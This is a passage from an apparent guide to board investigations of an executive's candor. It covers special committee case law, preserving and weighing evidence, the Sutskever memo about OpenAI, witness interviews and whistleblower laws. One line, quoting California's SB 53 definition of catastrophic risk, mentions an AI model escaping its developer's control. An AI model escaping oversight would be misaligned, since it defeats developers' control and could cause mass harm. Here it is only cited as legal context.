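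However, Jeffrey's report omitted two payments, totaling $95,950, that one of the companies had made to a builder for work on Perry's house. These were the largest payments to Perry that either side had identified. Martha found them among 14,000 documents that the committee later had to hand over. Jeffrey said he had known about them, and his lawyer argued that Perry's total pay was still reasonable and that any claim was probably too old. Those may have been good reasons not to sue. But the report mentioned an innocent family discount on building materials from about the same time, and Lamb thought the contrast raised serious doubts about Jeffrey's good faith.

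His review of the accounts was also cursory. Martha had urged him to search the companies' ledgers for personal expenses. He spent six hours on them in one day, without a plan, and took no notes. He looked mainly for checks made out to Perry, so his search would have missed payments to a builder or a credit card company on Perry's behalf. The summary of his interview with Perry recorded that Perry had "responded to questions" about his house, but not his answers.

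A candor investigation can fail in the same ways. In the invented case, searching the minutes for the word "laboratory" without questioning anyone at the laboratory would be the equivalent of Jeffrey's search.

### Investigations that judges accepted, and why size proves little

Ebel's investigation at Baker Hughes had faults, but Will accepted it, and the Delaware Supreme Court affirmed her decision in 2024. His report omitted possible conflicts of interest among the banks and lawyers who had advised on the deals. Will distinguished the case from *Sutherland* because Ebel had asked witnesses about the conflicts and voluntarily given the shareholders documents about them. His report also had a full section on weaknesses in the negotiations.

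Ebel never collected text messages from the people he was investigating. He asked for some but decided not to insist, because he had extensive emails and some people had told him they didn't text about business. Will accepted that as a reasoned choice. The same choice would be harder to defend in a candor case that depended on what an executive had privately told two colleagues.

In *In re Carvana Co. Stockholders Litigation*, McCormick (2024) approved a two-member committee's investigation at Carvana, an online used-car seller. Shareholders alleged that its controlling owners, Ernest Garcia II and Ernest Garcia III, had bought stock from the company too cheaply early in the pandemic. The committee members began by hearing the shareholders' lawyers explain their theory, and the committee's lawyers negotiated with them over which documents to collect. At least one member attended the interviews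 of both Garcias.

Members of the Carvana committee later forgot many details of their investigation. McCormick forgave this, writing that "memory is a fleeting thing" and that the committee had documented its conclusions well. A candor committee should also document its findings well, since directors may have to defend them years later.

The drug distributor AmerisourceBergen had a harder problem, because one of its businesses had pleaded guilty to a federal crime over how a subsidiary prepared syringes of cancer drugs. The business paid a $260 million criminal penalty, and a civil settlement added $625 million, according to Midpage's *Teamsters Local 443 Health Services & Insurance Plan v. John C. Chou* (2023). A one-member committee nevertheless concluded that the directors had responded reasonably to the warning signs. The judge found the committee's investigation sufficient and dismissed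 the suit, as Sidley's *Don’t Go It Alone?* (2024) reported. The guilty plea established that the business broke the law, but not that the directors acted in bad faith.

The investigations varied greatly in size:

| Investigation | Months | Documents | Interviews | Written report | Result in court |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| iGov | 4 | Not given | 12 | Length not given | Rejected over independence, inquiry and conclusions |
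| Sutherland | About 3 | Not given | Not given | At least 118 pages | Rejected over the inquiry |
| Baker Hughes | 9 | More than 110,000 | 22 | 320 pages | Accepted |
| Carvana | 7 | About 100,000 pages | 16 | 170 pages | Accepted |
| AmerisourceBergen | 7 | Millions | 77 | 365 pages | Accepted |
| El Pollo Loco | More than 12 | More than 249,000 | 14 | Length not given | Accepted |
| Oracle | Not given | Not given | 70 | 1,110 pages | Rejected over independence |
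| Coinbase | 10 | About 60,000 | 21 | 332 pages | Rejected over independence |
| OpenAI | 3 | More than 30,000 | Dozens | Probably none; short public summary | No court reviewed it |

Oracle's committee wrote by far the longest report and still lost. Carvana's won with a report about half as long as Coinbase's. Very small numbers can be a warning sign, as at iGov, but above some minimum the totals are not very informative.

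The document counts aren't measured the same way. In the Carvana opinion, McCormick refers to 100,000 documents in one place and 100,000 pages elsewhere. About 18,000 documents came from the files of 18 people, and the rest included news articles, public filings and court papers. In the Coinbase case, McCormick recorded that the committee had collected material from 31 people, but its total was lower than the Carvana total.

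A candor investigation may depend on very few documents. In the invented case, the investigators could read 30,000 emails and still reach the wrong answer if they missed the email to the customer or never asked the chief executive to explain it. For the same reason, the number of documents that WilmerHale read at OpenAI does not by itself show that its conclusions were right.

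## Records made at the time: finding, keeping and weighing them

In the invented case of the untested model, the June 11 email was better evidence of what the chief executive knew than any interview could have been. It was a contemporaneous record, meaning a document made at or near the time of the event it describes. When people dispute who said what, the main alternative to such records is memory, and by the time anybody asks, the witnesses have talked to each other, taken sides and sometimes lost their jobs.

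Memories also fade, even when the written record stays the same. Ilya Sutskever testified on October 1, 2025, about two years after he wrote a 52-page memo about Sam Altman for OpenAI's outside directors. According to the *Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript*, he could not remember when the directors had asked for it. He thought the request most likely came from Adam D'Angelo, and recalled only that D'Angelo had asked something like whether he had screenshots.

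Even a record made at the time can be wrong, and a person who expects a dispute may write with later readers in mind. Investigators have to secure the records quickly and then decide how far to believe each one.

### The first 48 hours

A legal hold is an instruction to keep all documents and messages that may be relevant to a dispute or investigation. In American courts, the duty to preserve evidence begins once a party can reasonably expect a lawsuit. A board that opens an inquiry into its chief executive should assume it has reached that point, because a dismissed executive may sue over severance and shareholders may sue over what the inquiry finds.

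A hold notice also alerts the subject, so the committee should copy what it can from the company's own systems before sending one. Whoever administers those systems probably reports, through a manager or two, to the chief executive, so the committee's lawyers can hire an outside forensic firm, and the board can order one administrator in writing to help the firm and discuss the work with nobody else. The lawyers should check privacy law first, because some countries restrict copying employees' messages without notice.

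On the first day, the firm copies email, workplace chat, calendars, shared documents with their earlier versions, and the logs of who opened or deleted what. It should include the accounts of the chief executive's assistant and chief of staff, who may have drafted the disputed briefing. Somebody also has to switch off automatic deletion. In the invented case, the head of safety did not complain until August. If the chat system erases messages after 90 days, those sent during the June 12 board meeting will be gone on September 10.

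On the second day, the committee sends the hold to the subject and the likely witnesses and collects their company laptops and phones at about the same time. The forensic firm makes a complete copy of each device, including traces of deleted files. It also calculates a hash of each copy, a string of characters that would be different if recalculated after anyone altered the copy. The subject should have no part in choosing the firm, searching the files or deciding which are relevant.

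The hold should name the chat apps people actually use and tell recipients to turn off disappearing messages in every relevant conversation, including on personal phones. It should also tell them not to reset or replace a phone, or reinstall an app, until the firm has copied the messages.

The company usually can't seize a personal phone, though a contract or policy may require its owner to cooperate. People are more likely to agree if an outside examiner copies only their conversations with named people between set dates, and nobody at the company sees anything else on the phone. If the subject refuses, the other people in the chat may still have the messages, but a disappearing-message timer normally erases everyone's copy.

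Screenshots used to be an easy way to save such messages. *Signal turns on screenshot blocking to limit operating-system AI access* (Robinson, 2026) reports that in November Signal, an encrypted messaging app, began blocking screenshots by default on iPhones running iOS 27, to keep the phone's AI assistant from reading chats. Users can turn the block off, and a witness can still photograph the screen with another phone. Signal's president said that assistants can capture message content and hold it outside the app's control, so investigators may sometimes find a copy in data the assistant has stored.

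Copying mailboxes in secret also protects an honest executive, though she may object that it treats her as guilty. The mailboxes may hold the message in which the head of engineering told her that the retraining was minor.

### When the messages are gone

Federal Rule of Civil Procedure 37(e) sets the penalties for losing electronic evidence in federal court. It applies if a party should have kept the information for a lawsuit, lost it by failing to take reasonable steps, and can't restore or replace it. Those steps don't have to be perfect. According to the official note on the e-Discovery Team website, the rule's drafters worried that companies were spending too much on saving everything because they feared severe sanctions.

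If the loss harms the other side, the judge may order measures no greater than necessary to cure that harm, such as letting witnesses testify about the missing messages. The judge may impose harsher penalties only after finding that the party meant to deprive the other side of the information. With that finding, the judge may presume that the lost information was unfavorable, tell jurors that they may or must presume so, or decide the case against the party that destroyed it. *The Ubiquitous Role of the Specific "Intent to Deprive" Requirement* (Allman, 2024) traces the intent requirement to a complete revision of the rule in 2015.

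In September 2026 a federal judge, Susan Illston, applied the harsher part of the rule in a lawsuit over staff cuts at FEMA, the US disaster agency (IBTimes UK, *Former DHS Aide 'Should Have Known Better,' Judge Says*, 2026). Karen Evans, a former acting head of FEMA, had created a Signal chat and set its messages to disappear after four weeks. On March 11, 2026, when she was already a defendant and an emergency motion from the plaintiffs was pending, she shortened the timer on one of her FEMA chats. She did not back up her messages until April 25. Illston found that Evans had intended to deprive the plaintiffs of the messages, and presumed that they were unfavorable to the defendants.

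Burris reports in *Trump officials caught 'intentionally destroying' evidence during court battle* that Evans once ran records preservation at FEMA's parent department and that her own lawyer had called her an expert on Signal. Another former official, Joseph Guy, had at least 26 FEMA-related Signal chats on his personal phone. While under a court order to search the phone, he reinstalled Signal, which erased every message.

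Delaware's Court of Chancery has its own version of the rule, which allows the harsher penalties for reckless losses as well as deliberate ones. Vice Chancellor Laster applied it in *In re World Wrestling Entertainment, Inc. Merger Litigation* (2026), a shareholder suit over WWE's merger with the owner of the Ultimate Fighting Championship. Bloomberg Government reported in *McMahon, WWE Leaders Sanctioned for Deleting Signal Messages* that after lawyers had issued document holds, WWE's longtime head Vince McMahon, its president Nick Khan and others changed the auto-delete settings on Signal chats. Their lawyers pointed out that the defense had produced 22,000 other messages.

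Laster found that McMahon and Khan had destroyed evidence and decided to presume five damaging facts true at trial, according to POST Wrestling's *Vince McMahon and Nick Khan sanctioned by judge in WWE merger lawsuit*. Law360's *WWE Merger Case In Chancery Settles On The Eve Of Trial* reported that the two sides then agreed in principle to settle. The defendants therefore never got to rebut those facts in court.

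Using a disappearing-message app does not by itself lead to a penalty. In October 2026 a judge said he was leaning against sanctions in a dispute between two web companies, WP Engine and Automattic. Automattic's chief executive, Matt Mullenweg, had posted publicly about using "Signal with disappearing messages". The judge called the post "admittedly problematic" but did not see enough to find that anyone had destroyed evidence, according to *Judge Says He’s Leaning Toward Denying WP Engine’s Bid to Sanction Automattic* (2026).

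A board committee can't impose court sanctions, but it can draw conclusions from missing messages. The most important factor is when the executive set them to delete. If all her chats have deleted after a week for years, the gap is probably habit. If she shortened the timer the day after receiving the legal hold, the committee can reasonably infer that she wanted to hide something. It should still limit the inference to what the lost chat was likely to contain. Missing messages with the head of engineering might bear on the safety test, but they wouldn't show that she misled the board about the company's finances.

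### Four evidence rules as tests of reliability

Hearsay is a statement made outside the current trial or hearing and offered to prove that what it asserts is true. Federal courts exclude it unless an exception applies, largely because nobody can cross-examine the absent speaker. A board inquiry isn't a court, so the committee may read any record it wants. Unlike jurors, it can also find the speaker and question them about the statement.

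The hearsay rules are still useful to a committee because they list the circumstances in which judges will consider a statement without questioning the person who made it. The table shows the four that matter most here, with requirements taken from the University of Iowa's *Article VIII. Hearsay (Rules 801-807)*.

| Rule | What a court requires | A question for investigators |
|---|---|---|
| Present sense impression, 803(1) | The speaker described an event while perceiving it or immediately afterward | How many minutes passed? |
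| Recorded recollection, 803(5) | The witness once knew the matter but can't now recall it well enough to testify fully and accurately. The witness made or adopted the record while the memory was fresh, and it accurately reflects what they knew | When did the witness write it, and will they vouch for it? |
| Business record, 803(6) | The information came from someone with knowledge, at or near the time. The business regularly makes and keeps such records, as a qualified witness or a certificate confirms, and the opponent doesn't show that the record is untrustworthy | Would this record exist if nobody had been quarreling? |
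| Opposing party's statement, 801(d)(2) | The party made, adopted or authorized the statement, or its agent or employee made it about a matter within their job while they held it. The other side is using it against that party | Are these the executive's own words, and is the context complete? |

The rule on an opposing party's statement is different because the statement doesn't have to be reliable. The person who made it doesn't need to cross-examine themselves and can explain what they meant. An employee's statement about their work can be used against the company, but not automatically against the chief executive personally.

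Some of the evidence in a candor case isn't hearsay. When investigators ask whether the chief executive told the board that the laboratory had approved the model, they need to prove only that she said it, not whether it was true. But they still have to consider whether the person who wrote her words down did so accurately.

When one person repeats what another said, Rule 805 requires each statement to separately satisfy the hearsay rules. Under Rule 803(7), if a business regularly records a certain kind of event, the absence of an entry can be evidence that the event did not happen. If board books routinely list security incidents and the June book omits a theft from May, the omission is some evidence that nobody told the board.

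The U.S. Supreme Court (2026) amended Rule 801, effective December 1, 2026, in a way that makes early records more valuable. Previously, if a witness's testimony contradicted an earlier statement, jurors could usually treat the earlier statement as proof of what happened only if the witness had made it under oath in a proceeding. Otherwise, they could use it only as a reason to doubt the witness. Bloomberg Government's *Federal Rules Changes Run the Gamut. Practitioners Must Take Note* explains that the amendment removes the oath requirement, so all such statements can now serve as proof. If a manager emails a colleague that the chief executive lied and later testifies otherwise, jurors may believe the email rather than the testimony.

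### Minutes, screenshots and private notes

Board minutes usually qualify as business records if the company secretary drafts them promptly after every meeting. But the board may not approve them until its next meeting, and several people may edit them before then, so investigators should collect every draft. If the secretary wrote "the laboratory has approved the model" and the chief executive changed it to "safety testing is complete," the edit is more informative than the final sentence. Investigators should ask the chief executive whether she was correcting a mistake or removing something she knew was false.

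A chat screenshot may contain the executive's own words, which a court would let the other side use against her. It may also contain a present sense impression, such as a director's text from the meeting saying "She just told us the lab cleared it." But a screenshot is easy to crop, and a missing line can reverse its meaning. "Fine, don't tell the board" looks bad if the next message, "until the lab confirms the number this afternoon," has been cropped out. Investigators should get the conversation from the company's server or another participant's phone and read what came before and after. If they can't, they should say in their report that they saw only a screenshot.

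Another executive may have kept dated private notes of his conversations with the chief executive. If he no longer remembers a conversation but wrote the note that evening and vouches for it, the note resembles a recorded recollection. It is unlikely to be a business record unless he took such notes routinely for his work. A date at the top proves little, so investigators should check when he created and changed the file, or where the page falls in a bound notebook. They should also read the entries that nobody cited. Notes that cover ordinary meetings and sometimes embarrass their author are more credible than notes that begin the week he fell out with the chief executive.

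Investigators need to treat the subject's own notes differently. If she wrote "Told board about the theft," the note is weak evidence that she did, because it helps her. If she wrote "Won't mention it until after launch," investigators have strong evidence of her plan, and Rule 803(3) lets courts accept statements of intent or plan. They still need to check whether she followed it.

### The Sutskever memo

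The memo Sutskever sent to OpenAI's outside directors is harder to weigh, because he compiled much of it from what another executive gave him. After he discussed his concerns with the directors, they asked him for supporting screenshots. He testified in his deposition that "most or all" of the screenshots came from Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer. He said he had been pretty careful and had wanted to build a picture from many small pieces of evidence.

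Sutskever had not checked the accounts with the people they concerned. The memo included a claim about why Altman had left Y Combinator, the start-up investor he used to run. Sutskever heard it from Murati, who was relaying a conversation with another executive, Brad Lightcap, and he never asked Lightcap about it. He also repeated Murati's account of why Greg Brockman had left an earlier employer, without asking Brockman. Sutskever said that he fully believed what Murati told him and that it hadn't occurred to him to check.

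The memo also accused Altman of lying to Murati about whether Jason Kwon, an executive, thought GPT-4 Turbo needed a safety board's review. Sutskever had not spoken to Kwon. He testified that he didn't know whether the model had gone through the review, and realized in hindsight that he hadn't known whether Altman supported or opposed the review either.

These answers make the memo weaker evidence, but they do not show that its claims were false. Murati may have been right about all of it, and Sutskever said he had not since learned facts that changed his view. Altman testified that he disagreed with the witnesses who portrayed him as dishonest (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026, *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’*).

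The memo as a whole does poorly under the four rules. Sutskever wrote it well after some of the events and for a single purpose, so it is neither a present sense impression nor a routine business record. Only the parts describing what he knew firsthand could count as a recorded recollection. He was also not neutral when he compiled it. He testified that he had considered removing Altman for at least a year, thought dismissal appropriate, and had given the directors his view of Altman before he sent them the memo.

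Some parts of Sutskever's memo deserve more weight than others. It reproduces texts between Altman and Brockman, and Altman's own messages are good evidence of what he wrote, regardless of who supplied the pictures. Sutskever also described Altman telling him and the researcher Jakub Pachocki conflicting things about how the company would be run, and he heard at least what Altman told him directly. The claims that reached Sutskever only through Murati count as one source, no matter how much of the memo they take up.

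Sutskever said he had since learned that secondhand knowledge is "an invitation for further investigation". The memo suggested people for the directors to talk to, including Bob McGrew and Nick Ryder, and contacting them was the obvious next step. Sutskever didn't know whether anyone had done so, and recalled no discussion with other directors about it.

Ilya Sutskever sent his memo criticizing Sam Altman to OpenAI's independent directors by disappearing email because he worried that it would leak. He had also written a similar memo criticizing Greg Brockman. Copies of both survived, but directors who receive evidence in a form that will vanish should have their own lawyer save it immediately.

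### How directors should record what management tells them

Directors can avoid much of this work by keeping better minutes. In the invented case, the minutes recorded that "management reported that safety testing is complete." A more useful entry would be: "The chief executive stated that the outside laboratory approved the model on June 5. Asked whether engineers had changed it since, she said no." This version names the speaker and records a specific claim and date that anyone can check.

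When a decision depends on a particular fact, directors should write to the person who knows it before the meeting and ask for a written answer. The head of safety, for instance, could confirm which version the laboratory tested. If an executive doesn't answer, the written question is still a record that they were asked.

The secretary should circulate draft minutes within a few days, while people still remember the meeting. If an executive realizes that something she told the board was wrong, she should correct it in writing at once. A prompt correction is some of the best evidence of honesty she can have. The secretary should file it with the original entry and leave that entry unchanged.

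### Section 220 and the case for thin minutes

Section 220 of Delaware's corporation statute lets shareholders with a proper purpose inspect company records, often to look for wrongdoing before they sue. The Yahoo ruling on officers' duty to inform the board came from such a request. In 2025 Delaware narrowed the records shareholders can ordinarily get to a list of mostly formal documents, including board and committee minutes, materials directors received in connection with their decisions, and questionnaires about directors' and officers' independence. Ordinary emails and chats aren't on the list.

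A judge can order the company to produce more records if the shareholder shows a compelling need and proves by clear and convincing evidence that specific records are necessary and essential. If a company has no minutes, the judge can order it to produce their functional equivalent, which might include emails. This gives companies a reason to keep minutes, but also to keep them bland and hold substantive discussions by chat. Executives may also prefer to deliver bad news orally, since shareholders can inspect a written briefing.

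Lawyers have legitimate reasons for advising boards to keep records brief. An opponent can quote a careless remark out of context years later. Directors who expect their words to appear in court may stop asking naive questions or arguing against a popular plan. Directors who each keep their own notes will also produce slightly different accounts of the same meeting.

Most of these problems come from recording the debate. Minutes can state what management told the board, what the directors asked and what they decided, without attributing opinions to anyone. Directors need that record because Delaware law protects them when they rely in good faith on officers' reports, and they may have to show what the officers told them. Sparse minutes also offer limited protection once a lawsuit gets past its early stages, when the other side can demand emails and chats.

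Removing information to reduce legal risk can leave the people in charge uninformed, and the removal can itself become evidence. During a trial over claims that Meta hid social media's harms, states revealed that Instagram's lawyers had cut data from a teen-safety presentation to limit the chief executive's "litigation exposure risk". Law360's *'News To Me'* reports that he testified this was "all news to me".

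### AI transcripts and fabricated evidence

Software that transcribes meetings could settle many arguments about who said what. It can also drop the "not" from "the lab has not approved it," or attribute one director's words to another. An AI summary is riskier than a transcript because it also leaves out part of what was said. A board that uses such a tool should have the secretary promptly check important passages against the audio, and should decide in advance how long to keep records of all meetings. Any legal hold must cover the audio, transcript, summary and any copies held by the software's supplier.

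In May, the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026), which drafts changes to the federal evidence rules, revised a proposed Rule 707 on AI output. The rule would apply when a party offers AI output without an expert, if the same conclusion from a human would count as expert testimony. The party would have to show that the output rests on sufficient data and reliable methods, which would ordinarily require an expert. A plain transcript might fall outside the rule, while the output of software that identifies speakers by their voices seems more likely to fall within it.

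The committee's draft note suggests asking what records a system keeps, what it deletes, and whether anyone can reproduce or audit its output. A board could ask the same questions before using an AI notetaker in its meetings.

The committee also drafted a Rule 901(c) for deepfakes, which are convincing fakes made with AI. Someone who calls an item fake would first have to present enough evidence to support that finding. The party offering the item would then have to show that it is more likely than not authentic, a higher standard than courts normally apply to authentication. The committee held the draft back because few courts had faced the problem. In a survey of federal judges, only fifteen reported dealing with deepfake issues.

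LCJ's *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee* says that the committee planned to consult technical experts in the fall and that an October symposium would consider whether either rule was necessary. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* later described officials as "inching toward mothballing" the project.

Investigators can adopt the deepfake draft's two steps anyway. An executive who says a damaging screenshot is fake should give a reason, such as that the message is missing from her phone or that its timestamp shows a time when she was on a plane. Investigators should then rely on the screenshot only if the original file, the server's records or another participant's copy shows that it is more likely than not genuine.

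## Interviewing witnesses and protecting them from retaliation

Investigators can use documents to learn what a chief executive wrote, but they usually have to ask people what she said aloud. Most of the people who know work for her, directly or through a manager, and she may still be in charge when the inquiry ends, as Sam Altman was at OpenAI. Employees who expect her to stay have a good reason to claim they remember very little.

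### From invitation to signed note

In the invented case of the untested model, investigators should start with the head of safety, who made the complaint. They need to know how he learned what the chief executive told the directors, who else saw his June 10 warning, and where the relevant messages are. They should then interview people who know something and have little at stake, such as the company secretary who drafted the minutes and the staff of the outside laboratory. The five directors who heard the chief executive on June 12 should all be interviewed on a single day if possible, before they compare memories. Investigators should speak to the head of engineering later, since he works closely with the chief executive and may want to avoid blame for calling the retraining minor.

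Investigators usually interview the executive under investigation last, when they know what to ask. This wastes time if she has a simple explanation. When only a few statements are in dispute, it is probably better to hold a short early interview about what she told the board and what she based it on, then a full one at the end. The early interview also puts her account on record before she hears what others have said.

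The committee's lawyers should invite witnesses by phone or at their personal email addresses, because the chief executive's assistant may be able to see company calendars. The lawyers should give the general subject, tell witnesses they may bring their own lawyer, and remind them to keep their messages. They should leave out the allegation itself, because it may be false and would hint at the answer the lawyers expect.

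The wording of a question can change what people remember. In *Reconstruction of Automobile Destruction* (1974), the psychologists Elizabeth Loftus and John Palmer showed students films of car crashes and asked how fast the cars were going when they "smashed" into or "contacted" each other. The average guess was about 41 miles per hour with "smashed" and about 32 with "contacted". An investigator should therefore ask "What did she say about testing?" well before "Did she say the laboratory had approved the model?", and should show the witness documents only after the witness has given an account from memory.

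For each important claim, the investigator asks whether the witness saw it happen, heard it from the subject, or heard it from a colleague. This question would have separated what Ilya Sutskever knew firsthand from what Mira Murati had told him. The investigator also asks about their interests, including stock and any hope of getting the subject's job, and whether anyone has tried to discuss the interview with the witness.

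One investigator should ask the questions while another takes notes and writes them up within a day or two. The witness then reads and corrects the write-up, and the investigators keep both versions. American lawyers often resist asking for a signature, partly because a witness in a later federal lawsuit can demand a copy of any statement they signed or approved. The committee can limit that risk by asking the witness to sign a short statement of facts, while the lawyers put their own impressions in a separate memo. In a dispute over who said what, a signature is usually worth the risk, because a witness can easily disown a summary they never saw.

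### The Upjohn warning

Before the first question, the lawyer should give an Upjohn warning, named after a 1981 U.S. Supreme Court decision. The lawyer explains that they represent the company, not the witness, and are gathering facts to give the company legal advice. Attorney-client privilege covers the conversation but belongs only to the company, so the company does not need the witness's permission to tell a government agency or anyone else what the witness said. The lawyer also asks the witness to keep the conversation confidential. In a candor investigation, the lawyer should add that they take instructions from the special committee, not from management.

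Someone accusing their boss should think hard about who might later control the company. If lawyers had interviewed OpenAI's employees in the few days between Altman's dismissal and his rehiring, the notes would have belonged to a company he soon ran again. A board can reduce this danger by resolving that only the committee controls the notes and that the law firm keeps them from management. But a later board could rescind that resolution, so the lawyers shouldn't promise witnesses that it will last.

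Some lawyers rush the warning that they represent the company, not the witness, because it makes witnesses nervous. This can cause trouble later, as it did at the chip company Broadcom. Its finance chief, William Ruehle, talked to lawyers who were investigating the company's stock options and whose firm had also represented him personally. When prosecutors wanted to use his statements, the lawyers testified that they had warned him. The trial judge doubted it, partly because nobody had written the warning down, and excluded the statements. An appeals court reversed that ruling in 2009 because Ruehle had known the information would go to Broadcom's auditors. Reading the warning from a script and recording that the witness understood it would have avoided most of that dispute.

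### What investigators can promise

Investigators can promise to give a witness's name only to people who need it, to keep the account from management, and to leave names out of their report where they can. They can't promise that the subject will never find out who spoke to them. If only two people took part in a conversation, the subject will know who described it. A court may also order the company to hand over the interview notes. Some witnesses will refuse to talk on these terms, as some reportedly did in Stanford University's inquiry into its president, but making them a false promise would be worse than losing their accounts.

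The company also can't demand complete silence from witnesses. Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) Rule 21F-17 forbids anyone to impede a person from telling the agency about a possible securities violation. In 2015 the SEC fined the engineering contractor KBR $130,000 for using a form that threatened witnesses in internal investigations with discipline if they discussed their interviews without the legal department's permission. The SEC knew of no case in which KBR had carried out the threat. Federal labor law also lets most nonsupervisory employees discuss working conditions with each other.

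It is safer to ask witnesses not to discuss the questions with colleagues while the inquiry is open, to explain why, and to tell them plainly that they may talk to any government agency and to their own lawyer without telling the company.

### Witnesses who need their own lawyer

Some witnesses' interests may differ from the company's, such as those of a finance chief who approved a misleading slide. The same may be true of the head of engineering in the invented case, who may have given the chief executive bad advice. The committee's lawyers can't advise such witnesses. Before the interview, the lawyers should tell them so and offer to pay for separate counsel.

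One lawyer who represents six employees will hear all six accounts, and may find it hard to advise one of them to contradict another. Lawyers for a witness and the subject sometimes agree to share information. This is generally lawful, but the committee should ask whether such an agreement exists, because the witness's account may reach the subject the same evening.

Former employees usually have no duty to cooperate unless they agreed to one when they left, and an old confidentiality agreement may make them afraid to talk. The committee should send them a written release from that agreement before the interview. Whether privilege covers these conversations depends partly on the court, so lawyers shouldn't assume it does.

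Former directors are often the best witnesses, because the executive allegedly misled them. But they may have lost their seats in the dispute and want to justify their votes. The committee can offer them the board papers from their tenure, ideally after they have given an account from memory. Those who refuse an interview may still answer written questions.

### A fair hearing for the subject

A committee should write to the executive under investigation several working days before her main interview, to avoid repeating the old OpenAI board's failure to hear Altman's side. The letter should give the date of each disputed statement, the audience, and the reason for doubt. For example, it might say, "On June 12 you told directors that the laboratory had approved the model. We have evidence that it had not tested the version you planned to release." The committee can thus tell her what she must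 answer without naming the person who complained.

She also needs documents, so if the committee has taken her laptop, it should give her copies of her emails, calendar and board papers for the period. She may bring a lawyer and suggest witnesses and records that the investigators have missed.

It is less clear whether she should see the most damaging document, which in the invented case is her June 11 email to the customer, before the interview. An executive who knows the investigators have it can prepare a story to explain it. But an innocent executive may have honestly forgotten one line written months ago, and can look guilty when surprised by it. One solution is to give her the whole mailbox in advance without pointing out the email. The investigators then ask what she understood about testing, show her the email, and let her add a written explanation within a few days.

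Before the committee adopts its findings, it should send the executive the passages that criticize her and consider her reply. British lawyers call this Maxwellisation, after the publisher Robert Maxwell. In *Re Pergamon Press* (1971), the directors of his company objected to how government inspectors planned to question them. Lord Denning held that the inspectors must let people answer before criticizing them, but that "an outline of the charge will usually suffice".

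Letting the subject respond to draft criticisms can cause long delays. Britain's inquiry into the Iraq war spent many months on this stage. A company committee can limit the delay by sending her only the relevant passages, setting a deadline of perhaps two weeks, and refusing to reopen points that her reply doesn't address. If she won't be interviewed at all, the committee should record her refusal and decide based on the other evidence. The refusal doesn't by itself prove that she lied, since her lawyer may have advised silence because of a lawsuit.

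### What the law protects

Almost none of the statutes that people in AI discuss would protect an employee who reports that the chief executive misled the board but knows of no public danger or broken law.

Section 1102.5 of California's Labor Code matters most for companies based there. It bars an employer from retaliating against an employee who reports what they reasonably believe to be a violation of law to a government agency, to someone with authority over them, or to another employee who can investigate. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* notes that the section does not cover contractors. The section refers to statutes, rules and regulations, but an officer's duty to be candid with the board comes mainly from court decisions, so it probably does not protect an employee who reports only a breach of that duty. It does protect an employee who also reasonably believes that the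 officer's lie concealed a violation such as a fraud on investors.

California's SB 53, a 2025 law on advanced AI, protects some employees even when the conduct they report is legal. It applies to developers that have used more than 10^26 computing operations to train a model. These developers may not retaliate against a "covered employee" who reports a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, according to the statute's text on FindLaw. LawAI describes covered employees as those "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". This could mean a small safety team or a large part of the staff, and courts may have to decide.

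A risk is catastrophic only if it threatens to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident of certain kinds, such as a model escaping its developer's control. The head of safety in the invented case is almost certainly a covered employee, but skipping a test doesn't necessarily create a danger on that scale.

He might be protected another way. SB 53 requires large developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million, to publish a safety framework and follow it. If the company's framework promised outside testing before every release, releasing the untested model would break the law, and section 1102.5 would protect any employee who reported it. Employees would not have that protection if the promise appeared only in a board resolution and not in the published framework.

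SB 53 also requires large developers to run an anonymous reporting channel for covered employees. The company must update the person who made a report every month and share reports and responses with its officers and directors every quarter. If a report accuses an officer or director of wrongdoing, the company need not share it with that person. This exception is useful in candor cases, but narrow. The statute doesn't specify who must run the channel or investigate, so a report about the chief executive could first reach a manager who works for her. A board should direct that any report naming a senior executive go straight to an independent director.

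LawAI found that covered employees may use the channel if they act in good faith, but are protected from retaliation only if they have "reasonable cause to believe" what they report. Someone with an honest but poorly supported suspicion can therefore use the channel and still lose their job if the company discovers their identity.

The rules on proof favor employees more. An employee must show that a protected report probably contributed to the company's action. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have acted anyway for legitimate, independent reasons. A judge considering a temporary order to stop retaliation must also weigh how the retaliation might discourage other employees from speaking. LawAI doubts that the state's maximum fine of $10,000 would deter a large company, though an employee can also sue for damages.

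Witnesses also can't be sure that California law protects what they tell a committee's outside lawyers, because both provisions specify who may receive a protected report and neither mentions such lawyers. A court might treat the lawyers as acting for the board, but a witness shouldn't have to depend on that. Having a committee member attend the interview would help, since a director has a better claim to authority over employees than an outside lawyer does. Directors themselves have less protection. San Francisco Public Press' *California's new AI safety law created the illusion of whistleblower protections* reports that early drafts of SB 53 covered contractors, board members and corporate officers, but that the final law covers only employees.

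Federal law adds little protection for witnesses at a private company. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 protects employees who report several kinds of fraud or violations of SEC rules, including those who report to a supervisor, but it mainly covers companies with publicly traded securities. Even at those companies, a lie told only to directors may not be among the kinds of fraud the Act covers. SEC Rule 21F-17 applies to private companies too. In 2023 the SEC fined one, Monolith Resources, $225,000 over separation agreements that made departing employees give up whistleblower awards. But the rule protects communication with the SEC about possible securities violations, not complaints to a board.

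The European Union's 2019 whistleblower directive protects contractors, shareholders, directors and former staff as well as current employees. Companies with at least 50 workers must have a reporting channel, acknowledge a report within seven days and give feedback within three months. Since August 2026 the directive has also applied to reports that a company broke the EU's AI Act. It covers only reports about breaches of EU law in the fields it lists, although some member states' laws cover other kinds of reports too.

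In May 2025 Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, a federal bill that would protect current and former AI employees and contractors. It would cover reports of a violation of federal law connected with AI, a security weakness that might let someone steal an advanced system, or a failure to respond appropriately to "a substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security. Workers could report to regulators, Congress, a supervisor, or anyone at the company they reasonably believe can investigate. A worker who won a case could get their job back and twice their lost pay, and no contract could waive these rights.

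The bill was still in a Senate committee in June 2026, according to Legisletter's *S. 1792*. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) reported that Grassley and Senator Chris Coons offered nearly identical protections that month as an amendment to the annual defense bill. Congress was still working on the defense bill in early December.

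| Law | Main coverage | Does it protect a report only that the chief executive misled the board? |
|---|---|---|
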